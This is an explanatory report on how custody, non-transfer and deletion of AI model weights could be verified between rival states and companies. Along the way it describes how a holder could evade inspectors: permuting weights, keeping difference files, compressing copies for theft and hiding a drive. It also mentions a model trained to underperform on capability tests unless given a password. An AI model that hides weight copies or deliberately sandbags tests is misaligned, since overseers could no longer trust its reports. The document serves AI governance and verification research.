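# Proving custody, non-transfer and deletion of AI model weights

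## Model weights and the three claims to be proved

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is stored as a computer file containing its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Companies and governments promise to guard these files against theft, share them with nobody, or destroy them. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so examining the original does not show how many copies exist. That makes it difficult for a company or state to convince an outsider that it has kept its promise.

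### Weights and how training produces them

A large language model is a long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed sequence, and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Designers choose the sequence of operations, called the architecture. The weights, which nobody picks by hand, are the numbers the calculation multiplies by, together with some that it adds.

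Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. The training program runs the model on existing text and scores each prediction with a number called the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 a loss of about 0.7. For each weight *w* the program then calculates a slope, ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss L would rise if that weight grew slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction:

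w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

The factor η is the step size. With a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.48. The program updates all the weights at once in this way, one batch at a time, over trillions of tokens. At intervals it saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Later training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or to solve problems by trial and error, usually adjusts the same weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty built around the United States and China, therefore counts all of these stages as training runs.

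Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training it. The research organization RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. According to RAND, the thief would then need only the model's architecture and computing power costing less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and the structure of the weights may reveal it anyway.

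The program that runs the model can be very short. According to SourceForge's *llama2.c* page, Andrej Karpathy wrote one in about 700 lines of C that runs models of the Llama 2 type without any other software, although in practice it can run only models of up to about seven billion weights. A much larger model needs a longer program because its weights have to be split across several chips, but everything the model learned is still in the weights file, not in the program.

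Nobody can recall a leaked file. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### The holder, the verifier and the copies

Suppose a state has a model with one trillion weights, which take up about two terabytes at two bytes each. The state has signed an agreement with a rival to delete the model by a certain date, and it reports that ten copies exist, in two data centers.

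This state is the holder, the company or state that has the weights and makes a claim about them. The verifier must be convinced of the claim and does not trust the holder. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, use the terms Prover and Verifier for much the same pair, though their Prover is always a state. The verifier may be the rival government itself or a body that acts for several governments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a technical body staffed by representatives of certain signatory countries. Its reason is that countries will not trust one another to enforce an agreement on themselves.

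A declared copy is one whose existence and location the holder has reported to the verifier, like the ten in the two data centers. Every other copy is undeclared, whether or not the holder knows of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines undeclared nuclear material more narrowly, as material that a state was obliged to report and did not. The definition for weights has to be broader to include copies such as a backup that an engineer made and forgot, or a thief's copy that the holder could not have reported.

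### What each claim asserts

The three claims are these:

- Custody: at every moment since training began, every copy of the weights has been accounted for, so that the holder can show where it was and who could reach it.
- Non-transfer: no copy has ever reached anyone other than the holder.
- Deletion: after the stated date, no copy remains.

One claim can fail while another holds. A forgotten backup in the holder's own warehouse makes the custody and deletion claims false, but non-transfer still holds because nobody else has received a copy. If the holder lends a copy to an ally that later destroys it, the non-transfer claim stays false, but the deletion claim may still become true. A copy that the holder openly places with a foreign cloud company can appear in accurate custody records and still violate a promise of non-transfer. Custody is the most useful of the three because it can support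 the other two. A verifier who has tracked every copy since the first checkpoint can see whether any went abroad and can watch the holder destroy the remaining ones one by one. A state that promises deletion years after training, without such a history, has much less evidence to offer.

All three claims are about every copy everywhere, including copies on machines that neither party knows about. One copy on a drive in a safe would make the deletion claim false, and searching known machines cannot rule out a copy on an unknown one. Harack and colleagues describe the general difficulty as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by using it in front of others, but showing that it lacks the capability may take a great deal of evidence of different kinds. They also write that credibly demonstrating that someone has not copied data is "extremely difficult".

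### Correctness and completeness

A holder's declaration is correct if every copy it lists exists as described, and complete if it lists every copy that exists anywhere. If C is the set of all existing copies and D is the set of declared copies, correctness requires D ⊆ C and completeness requires C ⊆ D. Custody requires the declaration to be both correct and complete at every moment.

Correctness is easier to prove than the absence of other copies, because inspectors can visit the two data centers, find the ten copies and check that each is the right model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one way to check a model without revealing its weights. A protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, computes a short fingerprint of the weights and code, called a hash, that changes if either changes. The chip signs the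 hash with its private key, and an inspector compares it with the hash from another occasion. If the two match, the same model ran both times, provided the hardware is secure. The paper warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for international use. Inspectors also cannot tell from a match whether an eleventh copy exists.

Proving deletion depends almost entirely on proving completeness. Inspectors may well watch the state wipe the ten declared copies and confirm that its account of those ten is correct. The state then declares zero copies. D is now the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so the new declaration contains no item that inspectors could show to be false. They still have to establish whether C is empty too.

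Nuclear inspectors have used the terms "correctness" and "completeness" for decades. According to the IAEA (2013), the agency has "both the right and the obligation" to verify both, so that it can give credible assurance that states have not diverted declared material and have no undeclared nuclear activities. Its inspections once concentrated on declared material at declared sites. Then undeclared material and activities were discovered at undeclared locations in some states that already had comprehensive agreements with the agency. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2020) treats the discovery of Iraq's weapon program as a matter of completeness. In 1993 the agency began a program to improve its checks for omissions, which led in 1997 to a model protocol for additional inspection powers. Even now, when the agency concludes that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities,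 it bases that finding on an absence of indications to the contrary, and it acknowledges in its glossary that absolute assurance is not possible.

Researchers on AI agreements have adopted the same division. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of large-scale computing from ruling out undeclared ones, which includes searching for hidden data centers. Harack and colleagues point out that computing power exists in a known and finite quantity, so the more of it a state accounts for, the less it can be using in secret, although secret chip production would make this calculation unreliable. The same reasoning does not work for weights, because declared copies use up nothing that another copy would need except disk space.

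### Theft and deceit

A declaration may be incomplete because of theft or deceit, which discussions of AI security often conflate. In a theft, an intruder or a disloyal employee has taken a copy without the holder noticing, so the holder's declaration is sincere but wrong. In a deceit, the holder has kept a copy or passed one to an ally and is trying to hide this from the verifier. RAND's 2024 study is about theft, and its recommendations are for AI companies that want to protect themselves. Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance". Harack and colleagues assume a state that wants to demonstrate its compliance while also looking for ways around the verification.

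| Claim | Honest holder, unnoticed theft | Dishonest holder |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | False: a copy exists that is missing from the records | False if the holder leaves any copy out of the records |
| Non-transfer | False: the thief has a copy | False if the holder secretly passes on a copy; still true if it only hides one at home |
| Deletion | False while the thief's copy exists, even if the holder has wiped all of its own | False if the holder keeps any copy or has passed on one that survives |

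Theft mainly undermines the claims of custody and non-transfer. It also makes deletion incomplete, because the stolen copy still exists. A holder that erased its own copies can still truthfully say that it kept none. Deceit can undermine any of the three claims, but deletion is the simplest to lie about because a hidden copy never has to cross a border or a network.

The two cases also differ in what counts as evidence. If the concern is theft, the holder and the verifier want to know the same thing, and the holder's access logs, camera footage and network records are good evidence as long as the thief could not alter them. These records are weaker evidence if the holder itself may be lying, because the holder supplies them. Better security does not solve this problem, since it protects a hidden copy as well as a declared one. A holder could also give its weights to an ally and claim they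 were stolen.

The rival of the state with the trillion-weight model will wonder whether that state has kept a copy. The state itself cannot be sure that no third country took one before the deletion date. Harack and colleagues, drawing on RAND's work, wrote that no civilian AI data center was then believed to be robust against serious attacks by a state with competent cyber forces. RAND grades defenses on a scale of five security levels for this reason.

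### Who makes such claims, and to whom

The least demanding setting is a company's own security pledge. By 2024 several AI companies had published policies that tied a model's capabilities to safety requirements, including security; RAND cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023. Such a pledge amounts to a promise to keep custody of the weights against thieves. The company writes the standard and usually judges whether it has met it. RAND argued that governments and others need a shared understanding of how a company's measures translate into actual security. The pledge is also limited to unreleased weights, since guarding particular copies is pointless once the company has made the weights public.

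Courts and regulators have gone further and ordered deletion. The US Federal Trade Commission first did so in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Its order, quoted in Jotwell, covered the personal data the firm had collected and "any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from that data. In 2021, the commission's settlement with the company Everalbum required it to "delete or destroy" within ninety days any models developed with unlawfully collected user data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2026) reports that other enforcers and private litigants have since taken up the remedy, and that they now also invoke it against systems that caused harm through their use rather than their creation. Such an order requires a named company, answerable to the authority, to delete by a deadline, so it does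 little about a copy held by someone else.

An agreement between rival states is the hardest setting, because the holder may be a government with the means to deceive and no court above it. The agreement's requirements depend on whether the weights may continue to exist. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers an agreement under which companies would have to stop frontier research but could keep serving their existing models. Custody and non-transfer are then the claims that matter. The 2025 draft treaty takes a similar approach. It limits further training of older models and acknowledges that preventing people from using openly released weights is not feasible.

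Verifying a promise to delete an existing model requires more than either of these. The verifier needs evidence that the holder's list is complete, this evidence can't depend on the holder's honesty, and the inspection must not leak the model. The draft treaty forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data out of a training facility. The trillion-weight model would need a similar rule, and the rival's inspectors would have to establish that no copy remains without ever being able to take one away.

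## Which files a pledge has to cover

The state with the trillion-weight model has declared ten copies. Training and running it also produced many other files. Some contain the whole model in a different form, and others would let engineers rebuild it for a fraction of the original cost. Before anyone can verify a promise to delete "the model" or not to transfer it, both sides have to agree which of these files the promise covers.

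### What training leaves behind

The table lists the main kinds of file, what someone would have if they kept only that kind, and how much of the original training computation they would have to repeat to recover the finished model. These shares are rough estimates based on how training works, not measurements.

| File | What it gives someone who has nothing else | Training still to repeat |
|---|---|---|
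| Final weights, including backups and copies at cloud hosts or customers | The complete model | None |
| Quantized version, with fewer bits per weight | A working model, often slightly less accurate | None |
| Fine-tuned version, trained further for a particular use | A working model with changed behavior | None, or a few percent to reverse the changes |
| Intermediate checkpoint | A weaker model that can resume training | The rest of the run: 10% if the checkpoint dates from nine-tenths of the way through |
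| Optimizer state, the training program's working data | Sometimes a complete copy of the weights, otherwise very little | None, or nearly all |
| Small add-on weights | An adjustment that needs the original model | Nearly all |
| Training code and data | The means to repeat the run | All, at first |
| Stored outputs | Material for training an imitation | Depends on how close the imitation has to be |

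Backups and hosted copies have the same contents as the original file and differ only in who controls them. When a developer serves its model from a cloud company's data centers, the weights are on that company's machines, where the storage system may replicate them automatically. Customers who run the model on their own hardware also have copies, but those who use it through an application programming interface (API) do not, because they only send requests and receive answers.

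A checkpoint from just before the later stages of training is poor at following instructions, but it already contains most of the finished model's knowledge. The amount of work it would save someone rebuilding the model varies, because trial-and-error training now makes up a large share of total training for some recent models.

The optimizer state needs more explanation. Large training runs commonly use a method called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight: *m*, the average of recent slopes, and *v*, the average of their squares. Leaving out a small correction for the first steps, it updates each weight like this:

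w(new) = w(old) − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the step size and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The two averages determine how far a weight moves but don't contain its value, so on their own they are nearly useless to a thief. However, many training programs calculate with 16-bit weights and store a more precise 32-bit copy among the optimizer's data. A holder that deletes "the weights" but keeps "the optimizer state" may therefore still have the more precise copy.

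Engineers can adapt a model by training a small set of add-on weights. Instead of changing a large table of weights W, they train two thin tables, B and A, and use W + BA in its place, so the add-on doesn't work without W. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the add-on holds 320,000, about 0.3% as many.

A state that deletes its weights but keeps its training code and data must repeat the computation to rebuild the model, but not the research that went into the code and data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the same ability would take about 4% of the original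 computation after three years. If the price of computing stayed the same, the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4 would fall to about $3 million. Unless research stops as well, the loss from deleting weights therefore shrinks each year for a state that keeps its data and engineers.

A pledge about files cannot cover everything needed to rebuild a model, because some of it is not in any file. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of them on.

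### When two files are the same model

A pledge can identify the model by its hash (the short fingerprint of a file), by its descent from the original weights, or by what it can do. Each definition covers a different set of files.

| File the holder keeps | By hash | By descent | By ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact backup | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Copy with one weight changed | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
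| Fine-tuned descendant | Not covered | Covered | Covered if it still passes the tests |
| Difference from a public base model | Not covered | Depends on the wording | Not covered |
| Encrypted copy whose key is supposedly lost | Not covered | Covered | Impossible to test |
| Equally able model with no connection to the original | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

A hash can confirm that a declared copy is the right model. But if an engineer changes a single weight from 0.5000 to 0.5001, the hash changes completely while the model's answers stay practically the same. Quantizing the file, encrypting it, or splitting it into pieces of a different size also changes the hash. Hashes therefore don't help against a holder who wants to keep the model and is willing to alter one number.

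A definition by descent covers any weights made from the original ones, whether by further training, quantization or blending with another model. An inspector can often detect descent by comparing two files number by number. A fine-tuned model's values usually stay close to the original's, while separate training runs start from different random weights and end with unrelated values.

The holder can hide a copy's resemblance to the original by reordering its weights. Suppose part of the model multiplies its input x by a table A, applies a simple function f to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a table B, which gives B·f(A·x). Swapping two rows of A and the corresponding two columns of B leaves the output unchanged. If A has 10,000 rows, there are 10,000! possible orderings (10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 and so on), all of which give the same model in a different-looking file. An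 inspector who suspects this can try to match up the rows before comparing the files, but needs the original weights to do so, and these may be unavailable once every declared copy has been deleted.

Descent is also harder to use as a criterion if the base model is public. Suppose the state made its model by further training one that anyone can download. It could subtract the public weights from its own, keep only the differences, and delete everything else. The file of differences would fail any test of ability because it doesn't work as a model on its own, but anyone could add it to the public weights and recover the secret model within minutes. The developers of the chatbot Vicuna published their weights in this form in 2023 because they had built it on Meta's LLaMA model, and the license did not let them redistribute LLaMA itself. A pledge therefore has to cover any data that can be combined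 with public material to restore the weights. It also has to exclude the public model and the many unrelated models that other people have made from it.

If a state has lost the key to an encrypted copy of the weights, the file is effectively erased. But no one can tell from the file whether the key is lost or hidden, which leaves only the state's word. It is safer to count the file as a copy until the state wipes it.

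Defining the model by ability avoids the question of whether one model was derived from another. The pledge would cover any model that scores above an agreed level on agreed tests, including disguised copies and good imitations trained on the original's outputs. It would also cover models that the holder developed independently, which makes it closer to a ban on a class of AI than a promise about one model. It would miss an unfinished checkpoint that is too weak to pass but needs only a little more training. A holder could also evade the tests by training a model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password.

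A pledge could also define its scope by computation, covering any data from which someone with access to public material could restore the model using less than, say, 10% of the computation originally used to train it. That would include late checkpoints, the file of differences and an optimizer state that contains a copy of the weights. It would at first exclude code and training data. But if the computation needed for training keeps falling threefold a year, retraining from code and data would take less than 10% of the original amount in a little over two years, and the pledge would then cover them too. The parties would have to decide in advance whether to apply the threshold to the computation needed on the day of signing or on the day of inspection.

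### How existing texts draw the line

MIRI's draft restricts changes to existing models rather than possession of them. It classes any training of an AI that predates the agreement as "post-training" and caps each such run at 10^23 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so a run modifying it could use about 3% of that amount. The cap would also prevent developers from finishing most unfinished checkpoints in a single run. A developer who had stopped a run of that size nine-tenths of the way through would need another 3 × 10^23 operations, three times the limit. However, the definitions and the article on training do not specify whether successive runs on the same weights count together, and runs below 10^22 operations need no approval.

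The draft's articles on training, chips and withdrawal do not require existing weights to be deleted, although they include detailed rules on destroying chips, including a certificate for broken ones. A state that leaves the agreement must hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The draft gives chipmaking equipment as an example of these assets and does not mention weights. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an earlier version of the text. Its penalties for a violation include giving up AI hardware but not models.

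This emphasis makes sense for an agreement meant to come into force before dangerous models exist. MIRI acknowledges in its draft that once a model could cause catastrophic harm simply by running, governments would need to control its use as well as training. The draft's chip limits would not be enough, because they leave groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. Sixteen of the common 80-gigabyte version have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the trillion-weight model at one byte per weight.

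The draft agreement would also lead to new copies, because its technical body can ask for checkpoints, including the final model, from training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. A later pledge to delete such a model would have to cover the technical body's copies too.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level on RAND's scale. It protects "covered models", meaning those that pass capability thresholds, as well as research and software that could help an adversary develop something comparable. It also protects inputs, which an attacker could poison, and outputs, which a rival could use to imitate or reverse engineer the model. Each organization sets its own capability thresholds. That is reasonable for a company deciding what to guard, but a rival state could not accept it in a treaty,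 because the holder could take a model off the list by raising the threshold.

The United States tried to restrict transfers of model weights in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created export-control entry 4E091. BIS reasoned that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule required a license to export a closed model's weights to any country if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS exempted openly released weights and placed no new restrictions on access through APIs. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another law firm, notes an exception that let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export controlled weights anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo.

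Whether a model crosses the threshold of 10^26 operations depends on its training history, which an inspector cannot read directly from the weights. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even above the threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The same file could therefore need a license until someone released a more powerful open model.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in May 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), and GAO knew of no steps the department had taken to repeal or replace it. The control on weights was therefore still formally in effect but unenforced.

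The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a similar exemption for models weaker than one that anybody can download. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to protect a model's weights until they release them publicly or securely delete them, but the code does not require deletion.

### Duties to keep what a pledge would delete

Some holders have promised not to delete weights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the models' possible welfare. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. A treaty written into law would presumably qualify,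 but a voluntary pledge to a rival company might not.

Good security practice can also make deletion harder. Thiergart and colleagues want critical assets to stay available as well as secret and unaltered, and the usual way to keep a file available is to store backups in several places. The holder must later find and wipe every backup.

Courts may also require a company to keep files. In the United States, a party that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can penalize it if it doesn't. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to keep chatbot outputs it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to keep new outputs ended that September. In a dispute over whether a model has memorized copyrighted text, the weights may be evidence.

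If a court orders a holder to preserve weights it has pledged to delete, the holder will break either the order or the pledge unless the pledge makes an exception. For instance, the pledge could let the holder declare the copy and store it under a seal that inspectors check. The custody claim could then remain true throughout the case, but the deletion claim would be false until the court released the copy and the holder destroyed it.

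## How large frontier weights are and how easily they can be hidden

The size of a weights file depends on how many weights the model has and how many bits the holder uses to store each one. A byte is eight bits, so a model with N weights at b bits each takes up:

size in bytes = N × b / 8

A trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per weight, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits. Developers usually call the weights "parameters", and they publish the number for open models.

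### Storing each weight with fewer bits

Quantization shrinks the file by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, such as those from −8 to 7. Suppose a block of weights contains 0.12, −0.31, 0.07 and 0.28. With a scale of 0.04, the program stores them as 3, −8, 2 and 7. Multiplying these by the scale gives 0.12, −0.32, 0.08 and 0.28, which is close enough for most purposes. The file also stores each block's scale, and engineers often keep the most sensitive tables at higher precision, so real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts.

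Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored at 4 bits. The formula gives 1.4 TB, but the files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face total 1.56 TB. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the same total. K3's number format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 TB. Tables stored at higher precision probably account for the rest.

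Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the same number of weights for the model's successor, which the company released in October 2026 and made available for download in November. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives the successor's size as about 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Those figures match the formula exactly, so they leave out any overhead.

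Mistral Large 4 has one trillion weights, the same number as the model in the running example. Mistral released the weights in October 2026, and Unsloth, a company that compresses open models, published several smaller versions. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4* guide reports how often each version agrees with the original on the most likely next token.

| Mistral Large 4 version | File size | Actual bits per weight | Agreement with the original |
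|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,115 GB | 8.9 | Not given |
| 4-bit | 605 GB | 4.8 | 97.8% |
| "2-bit" | 378 GB | 3.0 | 95.6% |
| "1-bit" | 233 GB | 1.9 | 90.6% |

The third column is the file size divided by one trillion weights. The smallest versions use more bits per weight than their names suggest, with the "1-bit" file using almost two. Agreement of 90.6% means that the compressed model would choose a different token about one time in eleven. Many of these differences are harmless, such as one synonym for another, but in a long piece of work an early difference can change what follows. Unsloth ran these tests on its own products.

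Further compression saves less space when the developer has already compressed the model. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash has 428 billion weights, and its developer stores most of them at 4 bits. According to Unsloth's *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash* guide, a lossless copy takes 259 GB and the smallest version 129 GB, a twofold reduction. Mistral Large 4, which started at 8 bits, shrank almost fivefold.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation reliably for most closed models, because the developers do not disclose the number of weights. But this uncertainty makes little difference to how easily a copy can be hidden. A model ten times as large as the running example would take up 20 TB at 16 bits and 5 TB at 4 bits, and the 4-bit copy would still fit on a single portable drive.

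### Compressing a model and repairing it later

The methods above produce files that can run while still compressed. Someone who only wants to store or move a model can compress it further and repair the damage afterwards with a little extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested this on two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They measured the results with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects on which guessing scores about 25%, and compared them with those of AQLM, a leading compression method for models that have to run in compressed form.

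| Model | Original score | Bits per weight | Score after repair | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 56.5% | 2.03 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| | | 1.15 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | | 0.58 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.5% | 3.01 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | | 2.26 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | | 1.5 | 48.5% | 34.0% |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The repair took one billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what Alibaba had used to train the model. Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights to check whether it could teach the subjects from scratch. That model scored 25.6%, no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

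However, the damage was worse than the test score suggests. On ordinary web text, the repaired model's loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about a third on average.

The larger model did much worse. At 1.5 bits it lost 22 points, about half its advantage over guessing, and at 3 bits the new method was no better than AQLM. Brown and colleagues repaired this model with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller one. More repair might have recovered more of the loss.

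The paper's claims of 100-fold and 160-fold compression are extrapolations from weight error, the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights. This error tended to be lower for larger models. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, it stayed very low even at 0.1 bits per weight, which is 160 times smaller than 16 bits. But Brown and colleagues did not have the resources to fully evaluate the Llama 3 models, so they have not shown that a model compressed this far can be made to work again. Their smallest version of Qwen2-1.5B, at 0.58 bits per weight, had already lost 8 points even after repair.

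At 1.15 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model would take up about 144 GB, and at 0.1 bits only 12.5 GB. A developer can try to make its weights harder to compress, but a holder planning to hide a copy would have no reason to do so. The method also had little effect when Brown and colleagues tested it, making their model only 3 to 10% harder to compress.

Such a holder hardly needs extreme compression, because the uncompressed file already fits on a small drive. Compression matters more to a thief who has to send the file over a network, since a smaller file transfers faster.

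### Storage devices that could hold a copy

The table shows how much of several common devices the trillion-weight model would fill. The dimensions are rounded.

| Device | Capacity | Dimensions | Filled by the 16-bit file (2 TB) | Filled by the 4-bit file (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large microSD card | 2 TB | 15 × 11 × 1 mm | All of it | 25% |
| Samsung T5 EVO portable drive | 8 TB | 95 × 40 × 17 mm | 25% | 6% |
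| LTO-9 tape cartridge | 18 TB | 105 × 102 × 22 mm | 11% | 3% |
| Kioxia LC9 data-center drive | 246 TB | 100 × 70 × 15 mm | 0.8% | 0.2% |

A microSD card is smaller than a fingernail and weighs about a quarter of a gram. The 16-bit file might not quite fit on one, because formatting uses some space, but the 8-bit file would leave almost half the card free. The Samsung drive weighs about 100 grams. The Kioxia drive is roughly the size of a pack of cards and could hold more than 120 copies at 16 bits.

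A copy in storage needs no power, but flash memory slowly loses its charge. The industry body JEDEC requires a consumer solid-state drive at the end of its rated life to keep its data for one year without power at 30 °C. A lightly used drive should keep its data much longer, and manufacturers of tape quote around 30 years for theirs. The holder of a hidden copy on flash would be wise to refresh it occasionally, which takes a computer and a few hours.

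### What a search could find

Guards searching a person can find a portable drive fairly easily, but a microSD card is much harder to find because it contains very little metal and fits inside a seam or a shoe. A person can also carry the card openly inside a phone or camera. In January 2010 the US Army analyst Chelsea Manning carried hundreds of thousands of classified military reports from Iraq to the United States on a camera's memory card. To stop people from carrying data out in their devices, guards have to keep all personal electronics out of the building.

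Searchers in an ordinary building have better tools. A nonlinear junction detector sends out radio waves and picks up the distinctive echo from semiconductors. It works even on devices that are switched off, but only at close range. Police also use dogs that can smell a chemical common in electronic storage devices. In 2015 one of these dogs, Bear, searched an Indiana house and found a flash drive that human searchers had missed.

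Neither the detector nor the dog can identify what is on a drive, so they are almost useless in a data center with thousands of legitimate drives. Inspectors there would have to examine the contents. Reading a full 246 TB drive at 10 GB per second takes nearly seven hours. Inspectors could read many drives at once, but they couldn't distinguish an encrypted copy of the weights from any other encrypted data. The holder would also object to a rival reading everything it stores.

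Without a tip, inspectors have almost no chance of finding one drive in a whole country. A drive in a drawer doesn't have the large electricity demand or heat output that can reveal a hidden data center. Even if inspectors could search a random 1% of all possible hiding places, they would have only a 1% chance of finding a single hidden copy. If the holder had hidden ten copies in separate places, the chance of finding at least one would rise to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, so a careful cheat would keep only one or two.

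### Whether a hidden file is usable

A weights file may be useless to someone who doesn't know how to run it. Running it also requires the program that carries out the model's calculations, the table that matches tokens to numbers, and suitable chips. However, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a quantized version of Large 4 runs on four chips.

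The program and its documentation take up almost no space. On Hugging Face, the code defining a model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 family is two files totaling about 132 kilobytes. One of the model's many weight files is 9.81 GB, about 75,000 times as large. The documentation folder of Moonshot's *Kimi-K2-Base*, a related model with a trillion weights, is 19 kilobytes, including a 9-kilobyte deployment guide. The table of tokens is usually a few megabytes. All of this would fit on the same memory card as the weights.

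These short programs rely on much larger software libraries, but the libraries are public. Moonshot AI's instructions for Kimi K3.1 Pro show how to install one such library, vLLM, and start the model with one further command.

A closed model is harder for an outsider to run, because its architecture may be unusual and the company keeps its serving software secret. A thief who took only the weights might need skilled engineers and some trial and error to get the model working. RAND observes that an engineer can memorize the architecture, so this obstacle probably would not last long, especially if an insider helped the thief. A state hiding a copy of its own model would not face this obstacle, because its engineers already know how to run the model and can store the software with the weights.

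## Why the deletion of a copyable file cannot be proved

A verifier that has almost no chance of finding a hidden drive might instead ask the holder to prove that it deleted the weights. But the state with the trillion-weight model could wipe its drives on camera, hand over its logs and invite inspectors to watch even if it had copied the weights the week before.

### The argument

The argument rests on three premises:

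- Anyone who controls a digital file can copy it exactly without changing the original.
- A holder with a hidden copy can do everything that a holder without one can do.
- All of the verifier's evidence comes from the holder.

If these are true, the verifier gets the same evidence whether or not a copy remains, so the evidence cannot show whether one does.

Copying sometimes leaves traces outside the file, such as a new access time or a log entry, but the holder controls these records. The holder also has an innocent reason to read the file, because running the model requires loading the weights into memory.

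The premise about hidden copies reflects the asymmetric burden of proof that Harack and colleagues describe. The state can prove that it has the weights, for instance by giving the value of the 700-billionth one, but failing to give that value doesn't prove that it lacks them, because it could be pretending not to know.

Probability makes the conclusion more exact. Let p be the verifier's estimate, before seeing any evidence, of the chance that the holder has kept a copy. Let d be the chance that the evidence would expose such a copy. If nothing suspicious turns up, and an honest holder never sets off a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives:

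P(copy remains) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 30% and d is 50%, the estimate falls to about 18%. A search of 1% of all hiding places lowers it only to 29.8%. If the holder alone produces the evidence, d is zero and the estimate stays at 30%, however elaborate the demonstration.

Cryptographers reached the same conclusion about encrypted messages. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare such a message with a locked safe. If the recipient returns the safe before getting the key, the sender knows that the recipient can never read what is inside. With a digital message, the recipient can return or erase one copy and keep another, which is "just as good as the original" once the key is available. European and Californian laws let people demand that companies delete their data, but Bartusek and Khurana (2022), in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion*,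 conclude that cryptography therefore cannot force a dishonest company to comply.

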